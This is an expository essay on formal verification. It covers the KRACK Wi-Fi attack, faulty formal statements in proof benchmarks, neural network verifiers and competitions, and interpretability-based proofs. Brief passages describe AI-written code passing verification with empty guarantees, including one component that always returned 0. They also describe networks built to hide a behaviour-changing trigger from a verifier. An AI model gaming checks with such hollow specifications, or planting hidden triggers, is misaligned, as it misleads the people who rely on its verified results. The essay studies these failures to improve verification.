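In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could decrypt traffic on Wi-Fi networks that used WPA2, the standard protection at the time. In 2005 other researchers had published a proof that WPA2's central part, the four-way handshake, was secure. The key reinstallation attack (KRACK) that Vanhoef and Piessens found did not contradict that proof.

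In the handshake, a device and a Wi-Fi access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh secret key. When the third message arrives, the device replies with the fourth, installs the key and starts encrypting. For each packet, the cipher combines the key with a packet number to produce a stream of random-looking bits, s. The device then sends c = m ⊕ s, where m is the packet's data and ⊕ means flipping the bits of m where s has a 1. The packet number goes up by one each time, so no two packets should use the same s.

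If two packets did use the same s, an attacker who captured both could compute

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ s) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

because flipping the same bits twice has no effect. The secret stream cancels out, and anyone who knows or guesses one message can work out the other.

KRACK causes this by blocking the fourth message. The access point treats the third message as lost and resends it. The device then installs the same key again, which resets its packet number to the starting value, so it encrypts new packets with streams it has already used.

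The 2005 proof established that the key stays secret and that both parties are who they claim to be. Vanhoef points out in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that both remain true during the attack. However, the proof's formal model did not cover when a device installs a key. Other researchers had proved the encryption secure provided that packet numbers never repeat under the same key. Nobody had proved that the handshake prevents them from repeating. The cryptographer Matthew Green observed in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that people had examined the handshake and the encryption closely, but apparently not the connection between them. The handshake was therefore secure as the theorem defined it, but not in the way Wi-Fi users needed.

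Following the written standard did not protect devices either. Windows and Apple's iOS 10 escaped the attack on the four-way handshake because they violated the standard by ignoring repeated third messages, though both were still vulnerable to a related attack. Some Linux and Android devices fared much worse. They installed an all-zero key, apparently because their programmers had followed a remark in the standard about clearing the key from memory.

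The first repairs also failed. Vanhoef and Piessens gave only informal arguments for their countermeasures, and the IEEE, which publishes the standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the pair found new variants of the attacks that defeated both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built the first formal model detailed enough to reveal the KRACK attacks. They proved that some of the later countermeasures stop those attacks and a much larger class of others.

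### How often formal statements are wrong

Errors in formal statements are common, even in widely used collections. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked all 488 problems in miniF2F, a popular benchmark of competition mathematics written in both English and Lean. They corrected more than 300 Lean statements. Sixteen were impossible to prove, some because of a missing bracket or the wrong library function. Another 169 were easier than the original problems, 81 of them excessively so. Typically the Lean version left out part of the question, added a helpful assumption, or covered only non-negative numbers when the original covered all real numbers.

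An oversimplified statement is more dangerous than an unprovable one, which only wastes effort, because people can mistake a proof of it for a proof of the real claim. The miniF2F benchmark had about ten times as many oversimplified statements as unprovable ones. Goedel-V2, the strongest AI prover that Ospanov and colleagues tested, proved 73 of the 81 oversimplified statements, but only 55 after they restored the intended difficulty.

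The Formal Conjectures collection has stricter controls. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, yet contributors have still had to fix 291 unfaithful statements in a collection that now holds 7,559. At least 83% of the errors arose in translating accurate, explicit sources. An audit of one frozen set of 100 statements found 14 that did not match their source. Of these, four were unprovable, seven were at least as hard as intended, and three were weaker than intended. That is a much better record than miniF2F's, and it suggests that expert review helps a lot but does not catch every error.

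For AI-written code, the figures are worse. Vempaty and colleagues used an existing method in which an AI model, in this case Claude Opus 4.7, writes Dafny code and software translates the verified code into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts at HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no "ensures" line, so Dafny had checked that they were well formed and would terminate, but not that they did what the task asked.

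The programs themselves were mostly good, since 92.6% of the attempts passed ordinary tests. The model was probably copying the example in its prompt, which had no guarantee and listed the expected outputs as runtime checks. Dafny assumes during verification that such checks will pass. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame reporting a single "verified" percentage, rather than the method.

They had seen a similar problem in their own system, VCG. In an early version, Dafny had accepted AI-written components whose guarantees didn't refer to the intended specification. One component guaranteed only that its result would not be negative, and its code always returned 0. About 27% of the accepted components failed a new rule requiring at least one guarantee to mention a condition from a separate specification file. They warn that failing this rule does not make a guarantee empty, because a programmer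 can write a good one without referring to that file.

When AI provers succeed on hard open problems, the reason is often a faulty formal statement. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove statements across the Formal Conjectures collection, and people who inspect its results mostly find statements that were formalised incorrectly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 open problems have a faulty formal statement, and a prover can settle half of those but only 1% of the rest. It will settle 25 faulty problems and about 10 genuine ones, so roughly 7 in 10 of its successes will be misleading even though 95% of the statements were correct. A developer who keeps trying safety properties until one passes verification could be misled in a similar way.

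### Checking a specification

The simplest defence is to isolate the statement in a short file, as the certifiers of the Riemann proof did. On Lean's discussion forum, Rute praised a template that does this, because a referee then has to check only the statement and the definitions it uses. But he noted that tools such as comparator depend on a trusted, independent party to write the statement, which he thinks is often unrealistic.

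A short file can also depend on long definitions. Buzzard recalled on the same forum that, in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, the community took six months to formalise an eight-page proof about objects that an undergraduate would know. Fewer than ten further lines connected that result to the statement Scholze had posed, but formalising them took more than a year because they involved objects that the Lean library did not yet contain.

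One way to test a definition is to prove consequences it should have. For example, a correct specification of a sorting routine should imply that the output is as long as the input. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, the proof fails and exposes the gap. More than a third of the Formal Conjectures collection consists of supporting statements of this kind, including 2,144 simple tests. Tsoukalas and colleagues required their system to prove that the formal definition of an integer sequence gave the correct first few terms before attempting a conjecture about the sequence. They still had people review the results, because a definition can give the right first terms and wrong later ones, and a conjecture can be formalized incorrectly even when the definition is right.

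Researchers can also test a specification by running it on examples. A check called Post2Exe turns a guarantee into a small program, then tests whether that program accepts outputs known to be right and rejects outputs known to be wrong. It would reject MaxCorrect if someone supplied 0 as a wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7. Vempaty and colleagues applied Post2Exe and three related checks to 1,316 programs that VCG had verified and that had passed their tests. Only 535 (about 41%) passed all four checks. For most of these programs, then, the code seemed to work, but the verified specification or another part of the package failed at least one check.

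Running the code on examples also helps. VCG produced 1,080 fully verified Rust programs for one set of tasks, and 124 of them failed tests that the system had not seen. On a harder set, 229 of 1,545 failed. A weak specification is one likely cause, but according to the VCG paper, faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also explain some failures. Examples of either kind can't reveal a requirement that none of them tests.

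In mutation testing, a tester deliberately breaks the program and runs the verifier again. If the verifier still accepts it, the specification doesn't constrain whatever the tester broke. Replacing a proper sorting routine with one that returns an empty list would expose the weak guarantee. Cremers and colleagues did something similar with their model of WPA2. When they left out the countermeasures, the KRACK attacks reappeared, which is good evidence that the model was detailed enough to represent those attacks. But a specification can be sensitive to changes and still be wrong. If somebody changed the cap in the infusion filter from 30 to 50, the proof that f(x) ≤ 30 would fail, as it should, but the failure would not reveal that 30 was in the wrong unit.

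Two people can also formalise the same requirement independently and then try to prove that their versions are equivalent, though this takes more work. The comparison catches slips that only one of them made, but not a misunderstanding they share or a mistake in the original requirement. Several attempts to formalise Erdős Problem 978 revealed that the published question lacked necessary conditions, such as that a certain number is not a power of two. Two people who each formalised the published question faithfully could have agreed on a statement that lacked those conditions.

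### Why mathematics has an easier time

Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann Hypothesis means, and many other problems are even easier to state. *OEIS Open* (2026) rates the risk of misformalising conjectures about integer sequences as relatively low, because these conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, without long chains of definitions.

When a mathematical statement is ambiguous, someone can often say what it was supposed to mean. AlphaProof Nexus solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, in a version where certain functions took real values. Green then clarified that he had meant complex values. The team formalised the intended problem with a candidate counterexample, and the system proved that the counterexample worked.

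Software rarely has someone like Ben Green who can check a formal statement against the intended one. Metz, reporting for the New York Times on start-ups that want AI to verify the world's software, notes that someone must first specify how an application should behave, and that software is much messier than mathematics. People disagree about what a word such as "harm" means, so there may be no intended statement for a formalisation to match.

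Researchers have tried to supply one. Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson proposed a definition in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), which compares what happened with what would have happened under some default action. In a simplified form, let U(y) be a number for how good an outcome y is for the person affected. If y is the actual outcome and y* is the outcome that the default action would have produced, then

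harm = max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

The harm is how much worse off the person is than under the default, or zero if they are no worse off. When y* is uncertain, one averages over the possibilities.

This formula is precise enough for a machine to check, given a formal model of the patient. Suppose a pump always delivers nothing, and it is connected to a patient who will die without the drug. If the default action is to give no drug, the patient would have died anyway, so y and y* are the same and the harm is 0. A proof assistant could then certify that this pump never harms anyone. If the default is the dose that the doctor prescribed, the same pump does enormous harm. The formula doesn't determine which default is right. Applying it also requires values for U, which involves deciding, for example, how to weigh pain against alertness, and a claim about what would have happened, which nobody can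 observe.

The definition still has some value, because people can use it to see exactly what they disagree about. But the disagreement is about medicine and ethics, and a proof would have to assume one side of it. Deception and consent raise similar difficulties. On most accounts, deceiving someone involves intending them to believe something false, so a formal definition would need a test for what a system intends and what a person believes. Valid consent depends on whether someone understood what they were agreeing to and was free to refuse.

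Supporters of verification can reply that many useful safety properties don't need such words. An engineer can state in a line or two that a pump never runs faster than 30 millilitres per hour, that an AI system sends no email until a person has pressed a button to approve it, or that a program never writes outside its own memory. Writing outside memory is a common type of flaw that attackers exploit. Each property rules out a specific way of causing harm rather than all harm, and experts can usually agree on whether the formal version is right.

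This reply seems largely correct, and it is a good reason to verify narrow properties rather than wait for a definition of harm. But KRACK shows that proofs of narrow properties can still omit one that matters. Researchers had precisely stated and proved that the session key stays secret, and it did. KRACK violated a different property, that a device never resets its packet number while using the same key. This property is just as narrow and no harder to state, but for twelve years nobody had included it in a proof of the handshake.

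## What can be proved about a neural network's behaviour?

The bound proved for the infusion filter holds for any network behind it. Many safety claims, however, are about the network itself, for example that it never outputs an instruction for an aircraft to carry on when another one is straight ahead. A trained network is a fixed list of arithmetic operations, so a program can sometimes prove such a claim even though nobody knows how the network produces its answers.

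In its standard form, the problem involves a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The verifier tries to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

X is usually a box, meaning that each input has a lowest and a highest value. Y is usually a set of simple inequalities, such as "output 1 is larger than output 2".

### A network with two hidden units

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Here is a network with two of them, whose inputs x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1:

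h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose someone wants to prove y ≤ 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity in turn. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. So does h₂, and therefore y ≤ 2. This bound is true but too weak to prove y ≤ 1.5. In fact h₁ and h₂ cannot both equal 1, because h₁ = 1 requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, while h₂ = 1 requires the opposite. Interval arithmetic misses this because it bounds each quantity separately. The method is sound but incomplete. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods can make "stupid mistakes", but adds that they work well in practice.

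Splitting the problem into cases removes the mistake. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. So y ≤ 1 in both cases, which proves that y ≤ 1.5.

Within each case the ReLUs are linear functions, which computers handle easily, but there can be too many cases to check. A unit is undecided if its input could be positive or negative, and each undecided unit has two cases. In this example, one split settled both units because their inputs are opposites. If n undecided units can vary independently, there are 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

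A cleverer method might avoid most of these cases, but probably not for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. Their proof turns the logic puzzles that SAT solvers work on into networks. Take a condition such as "a or b or not-c". If true is 1 and false is 0, then

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

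equals 1 when the condition is met and 0 when it isn't. A network that adds up n of these expressions can output n only if some choice of true and false values satisfies all n conditions (further units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1). A tool that always answered quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no program can.

This result concerns the worst case, and trained networks are not designed to be hard to verify. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, often had to split only about 10% of the ReLUs before the rest were settled.

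### Bounds made of straight lines

Most of today's leading verifiers use linear bound propagation. Instead of giving each unit a lowest and a highest number, they bound it with straight-line formulas in the inputs. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. In the example, this gives

h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2
h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2

Adding the two lines cancels x₁ and x₂ and gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. The formulas keep the connection between h₁ and h₂ that intervals lose.

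For a lower bound, the verifier can use the line αz, which is never above ReLU(z) when α is between 0 and 1. Some values of α give tighter bounds than others, so the verifier searches for a good one. A poor search gives a looser bound, but the bound is still true because it holds for every α in that range.

In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the real ReLUs add up from layer to layer, and the final bound may be too loose to prove the property. If so, the verifier uses branch and bound. It picks an undecided unit, splits the problem into one subproblem where the unit's input is positive and one where it is negative, and bounds each. It discards any subproblem where the bound proves the property and splits the others again. If no subproblems remain, the property holds.

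*Beta-CROWN* (2021) introduced a fast way to account for the condition that each split adds, replacing calls to a much slower solver. It adds the condition to the bound with a multiplier β. Any β of zero or more gives a true bound, so the program can search freely for the β that gives the tightest one. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines the searches over α and β and runs many subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

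### Collision avoidance

The field's best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which might have been too large for certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 small networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system follows the one with the lowest score.

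Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. Two were that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead, and both held for all 42 networks tested. Another, that one network advises a strong right turn when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left, also held. Reluplex was slow, taking about 110 hours to prove one property for 41 networks and timing out on the other four.

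One of the violated properties was that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks. People later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. A violation of another property exposed a discrepancy with the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. Reluplex reported a violation in both cases, and only people who knew the system could tell which was harmless and which was a fault.

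Verifying the ACAS Xu networks is no longer an open research problem. In the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with less than two minutes allowed for each. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. These proofs cover only the advice a network gives at a single moment. Katz and colleagues left to future work the question of whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision.

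### How far verifiers reach

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on thirteen tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

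| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Violated | Unsettled or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | Image classification | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | Image classification | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
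| ViT | Image classification | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The 94% is not an estimate of how often a verifier would succeed on a user's own network. Nearly a third of the problems come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny. On the other hand, the people who proposed some of the image benchmarks removed the easy cases beforehand.

A larger network is not always harder to verify. VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the ViT networks, yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGGNet16 problem and only 62% of the ViT ones. The ViT networks are transformers, the type of network used in language models. A transformer multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and it uses a curved function called softmax. A ReLU can be split into two cases that are each exactly linear, but no finite number of cases makes a curve exactly linear. The proposers had already made these transformers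 easier to verify by using only two or three layers and replacing one standard component with a simpler one.

Some properties remain hard to verify even in networks trained to make verification easy. In tests for another benchmark, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds to verify each of 60,000 properties of six such image classifiers. It timed out on 5% of the properties overall and on 14% for the worst network.

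### Language models

The safeNLP benchmark is the competition's main language test. One of its two datasets contains users' questions about whether they are talking to a robot, and the other contains medical queries. An existing language model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A network with 128 hidden units then sorts the 30-number embedding into one of two classes.

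The proposers constructed each problem by rewording a sentence in many ways, computing the embeddings, and drawing the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier had to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. It succeeded for 418 of the 1,080 boxes, and the other 662 contain a misclassified point.

Both verdicts are about embeddings, and apply only indirectly to sentences. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not be the embedding of any sentence. A proof covers every point in the box, but a rewording that nobody thought of could have an embedding outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that computes the embeddings.

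*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives methods for certifying attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much each word draws on the others, in language models the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2. One kind of certificate proves that a head gives its highest score to the same word, or fragment of a word, for every input in a region. In a test on BERT-tiny, certificates for a region built from paraphrases could distinguish two heads, but certificates for a tiny ball around the input could not.

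Published proofs seem to reach only about as far as GPT-2, which dates from 2019. A proof about which tokens an attention head attends to also establishes much less than a proof about what the model writes would. Researchers are working on tighter bounds for attention, for example in *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026), but nobody appears to have proved a useful property of the text a current chat model produces.

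### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its standard guarantee in 2019. The method makes many copies of an input and adds different random noise to each. The noise in each input value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An ordinary classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the answer.

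Let p be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label. The answer then stays the same for every input within a distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is less than t, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that function.

To see why, suppose someone moves the input a distance r in some direction. The classifier most vulnerable to this move gives the top label exactly when the noise in that direction is below some cutoff. For that to happen with probability p, the cutoff must be σΦ⁻¹(p). Moving the input lowers the cutoff by r, so the probability of the top label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). As long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), this probability is above one half, so the top label is still the most likely one.

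With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. If 0 stands for black and 1 for white, turning one black pixel white is a change of distance 1, which is within R and so would not change the answer. But a change of size R spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a typical colour photograph would alter each by only about 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

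Nobody knows the true probability exactly, so users estimate it by sampling. If 688 noisy copies in a row get the same label, then either the probability is at least 0.99 or something with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance has happened. The guarantee therefore holds with 99.9% confidence. A proof assistant could check the theorem, but the estimate of the probability would still come from an experiment. The guarantee also covers only the vote, not the original network run without noise, and the vote requires running the network hundreds of times for each input.

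### Wrong verdicts

Verifiers are complicated programs and sometimes give incorrect results. The organisers of the 2026 competition recorded at least one from eight of the thirteen tools, counting missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false claims that a property holds. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, which its developer blames largely on a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one.

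False claims that a property holds are the more dangerous mistake and harder to catch. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they treat such a claim as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the ViT benchmark, the tool ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, while the next best tool proved 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT got full marks. But the proposers had already removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound tools. ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. Its ViT score would be the same whether it has a much better method for transformers or up to 77 of its verdicts lack a valid proof.

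Another tool, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when an extensive search finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still earned points for 115 of them on ACAS Xu, and all 115 happened to be right.

Two benchmarks test for unsoundness directly. One turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof. The other, SoundnessBench, hides counterexamples where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, and the team's only incorrect result was on that benchmark.

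Some errors come from rounding. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so 10¹⁶ + 1 is rounded to 10¹⁶. The order of operations can therefore change the result: (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. If a verifier adds numbers in a different order from the deployed network, it can calculate a different output.

Attackers can exploit a verifier whose proof of soundness assumes exact arithmetic. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found inputs that changed a network's answer inside regions where such a verifier, sound and complete in theory, had certified the answer as fixed. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues designed networks that such a verifier would wrongly certify. They used weights of very different sizes to hide a trigger that changed a network's behaviour. A supplier who wants a bad network to pass could look for such errors, as Ramana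 Kumar looked for bugs in Lean's checkers.

Katz and colleagues had recognised the problem in 2017. Exact arithmetic was at least ten times slower, so Reluplex used rounded arithmetic and regularly measured the accumulated error. They wrote that these checks increased confidence but did not guarantee soundness.

### Certificates for networks

The remedy, as for other solvers, is a certificate that a small program can check. In the two-unit example, a certificate that y is never as high as 1.5 has one entry for each case. For the case x₁ ≥ x₂, it lists four facts:

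1. y ≥ 1.5 (the violation to rule out)
2. y = x₁ − x₂
3. x₁ ≤ 1
4. x₂ ≥ 0

The last three give y ≤ 1, which contradicts the first. In larger problems, the entry must also include a multiplier for each inequality. Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear inequalities is contradictory, adding them with suitable multipliers produces a contradiction.

The checker recalculates the sum for each case, without needing to search. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) notes that it also needs no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable. If rounding errors caused the verifier to give a false verdict, the sum for at least one case will fail the check, and the user will be warned.

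The first checker for certificates from Marabou, a widely used verifier, was an ordinary C++ program, so it was open to the same doubts about rounding and bugs as Marabou. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, together with formal proofs about the checker and the mathematics it uses. Verifying a whole network verifier in this way is usually infeasible, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Certificates matter more as AI starts to write the verifiers. Two researchers produced Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It had no incorrect results, but a certificate would be a better reason to trust it than success in one competition.

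Certificates can be very large, though, because a proof that no counterexample exists may need to cover an enormous number of cases separately. A method that always produced short certificates would settle a famous open problem in computer science, and may well be impossible. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that producing certificates also uses a lot of memory and forces verifiers to switch off some of their shortcuts. The best method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces the average certificate size by 37% to 82%. According to *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), an earlier version of the Imandra checker could skip parts of a proof to save time, but this gives up some of the reliability that the checker is meant to provide. VNN-COMP does not yet require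 certificates, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal.

As with the infusion filter, even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its calculations. The competition's organisers had to fix the exact software that decides whether a counterexample is valid, because the result in borderline cases can change with the software version or the hardware. An engineer could account for rounding by proving a slightly stronger property, such as y ≤ 1.4, and separately proving that rounding never changes y by more than 0.1.

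### Small regions

Many of the competition's image problems are about local robustness. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input whose values each differ from those of x by at most δ. This rules out one kind of adversarial example, in which a change too small to notice makes the network give a different answer.

A network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust but often wrong, so researchers also report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the network is provably right throughout the region. One of the certified-training networks, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, has an ordinary accuracy of 84% and a certified accuracy of 66% when each value can change by up to 2/255. A comparable network trained for changes of up to 8/255 has an ordinary accuracy of 57% and a certified accuracy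 of 35%.

The regions can also be far smaller than the changes a system will encounter. The MetaRoom benchmark tests object recognition by robots with moving cameras. The best tools settled 99 of its 100 problems, but those problems cover movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, which a robot's camera would exceed almost at once. A local proof also covers only the area around one chosen input, so proofs for 200 photographs don't cover the next photograph the network is given.

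A proof can guarantee that no attack inside the region of inputs it covers will succeed, which testing could not do. It is much weaker evidence that a system is safe in general, because accidents often involve inputs that are nothing like the ones people chose for the proof.

Proofs about networks are more useful for safety when the region covers a whole situation. The ACAS Xu property about an aircraft directly ahead covers a range of distances and speeds, and an engineer can explain why it matters. The cersyve benchmark goes further and requires tools to determine whether a network meets two safety conditions in every state a controlled machine can be in, within stated limits. Three tools settled all twelve problems. These networks have two to six inputs, each a physical quantity, so people can describe the dangerous situations in numbers.

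A proof that a chat model never helps anyone build a weapon would need an input set X containing every request for such help, however phrased or disguised, and an output set Y containing every reply that gives no such help. Nobody knows how to write either set as a list of inequalities.

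## Must anyone understand a network's internals to prove things about it?

A computer can prove a claim about a network by trying every possible input. Nobody needs to know how the network works, but the method is practical only when there are few inputs. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A model that reads four tokens from a vocabulary of 64 has 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. A model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, far too many to try, and each additional token multiplies that number by 50,000.

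A proof about a larger model has to cover many inputs at once. Bound propagation does this without requiring anyone to know what the network has learned, but its bounds loosen as networks get deeper. Someone who knew which algorithm a network had learned might find a better way to cover many inputs at once.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on models small enough to check on every input, so they could compare each shortcut with the exact answer. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Across all 16.8 million possible inputs, the models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

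The researchers then worked out how one of the models did it. The attention head gives each of the four numbers a weight that depends almost entirely on the number's size. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The head then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their weights. Given 5, 61, 12 and 60, it puts about 77% of its weight on 61, about 23% on 60 and almost none on the other two, so 61 gets the highest score. Measurements on the other 150 models suggested that they worked the same way.

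Each proof combines a program that calculates a number from a model's weights with a theorem that, for any model with a given architecture, this number never exceeds the model's accuracy. Running the program on a particular model therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy. The theorem holds however the model works, so a mistaken explanation of the model can make the bound low but not false. People can rely on the bound without believing or even knowing the explanation that inspired the program.

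The first shortcut replaces complicated inputs with simpler ones. For the input 12, 40, 7, 25, the simpler inputs have the same largest number (40), the same last number (25) and at most one other number from the original, such as 40, 12, 12, 25 or 40, 7, 7, 25. Because attention produces a weighted average, a model that gets all of these right must also get the original right. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

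Still shorter proofs bound different parts of the model separately and assume the worst for each, which can make the overall bound much looser. Suppose a score is f + g, and both parts depend on the same number y. When y = 0, f is 0 and g is about 10. When y = 1, f is 10 and g is about 0. Something else moves g up or down by at most 0.1, so the score is never below 9.9. Adding the lowest f to the lowest g gives a bound of only −0.1, because f is lowest when y = 0 and g is lowest when y = 1. Someone who knows that g depends almost entirely on y can add g's average for each y to f, which gives 10, and subtract 0.1 for the worst case to recover the bound of 9.9.

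Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. The table compares four of them, with results averaged over the 151 models and the compute required rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Separate parts, with the averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
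| Separate parts, without the trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column measures how much of the model's behaviour a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers still needed to describe that behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure were right. Trying every input assumes no structure, so it still needs one number for each of the 64 output scores on each of the 16.8 million inputs.

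The first shortcut cuts the work by a factor of about 4 million and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The next cuts it by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points. Across all the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which is the main evidence that short proofs require understanding. Accurate understanding also helped when proof length was fixed. Proofs that assume attention depends only on a number's size proved more about the models where that assumption was closer to true.

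These are bounds on average accuracy, which is not always enough to support a safety claim. A proof that a model is right on at least 95.3% of inputs allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers and doesn't show which inputs produce them.

### Small errors that pile up

Gross and colleagues could not shorten their proofs indefinitely, even though they understood these models unusually well. One obstacle was calculating the attention weights, which requires multiplying four matrices (grids of numbers). Keeping only the main pattern in the product leaves a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying takes less computation, but the proof must then allow for the four errors combining in the worst possible way. They found that this made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the resulting proofs established almost nothing.

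Suppose 10,000 errors of 0.01 each push a result up or down. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. But a proof must allow for a total of 100 unless it can rule out all the errors pushing the same way.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors cancel. In those cases, the leftover numbers in the network just don't happen to line up, and showing this requires doing the full multiplication. That was feasible for their one-layer models, but a deep network has many more places for errors to accumulate. A person could understand the network's algorithm perfectly and still have no useful bound, which is a serious problem for the hope that interpretability will make it possible to prove things about large models.

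### Proofs as a test of explanations

A proof too weak to reassure anyone about safety can still show whether an explanation is any good. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied small networks trained on groups. A group is a set of things with a rule for combining any two into a third, such as the hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. They argued, from four lines of evidence, that these networks turn each element into a matrix, multiply the matrices and translate the result back.

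*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that this account and a later one had missed much of the networks' internal structure. It proposed a fuller explanation and turned it into compact proofs of the kind Gross and colleagues had used. The proofs gave good bounds for a large fraction of the networks. The failures were also informative, because many of the networks without a good bound turned out not to fit the explanation.

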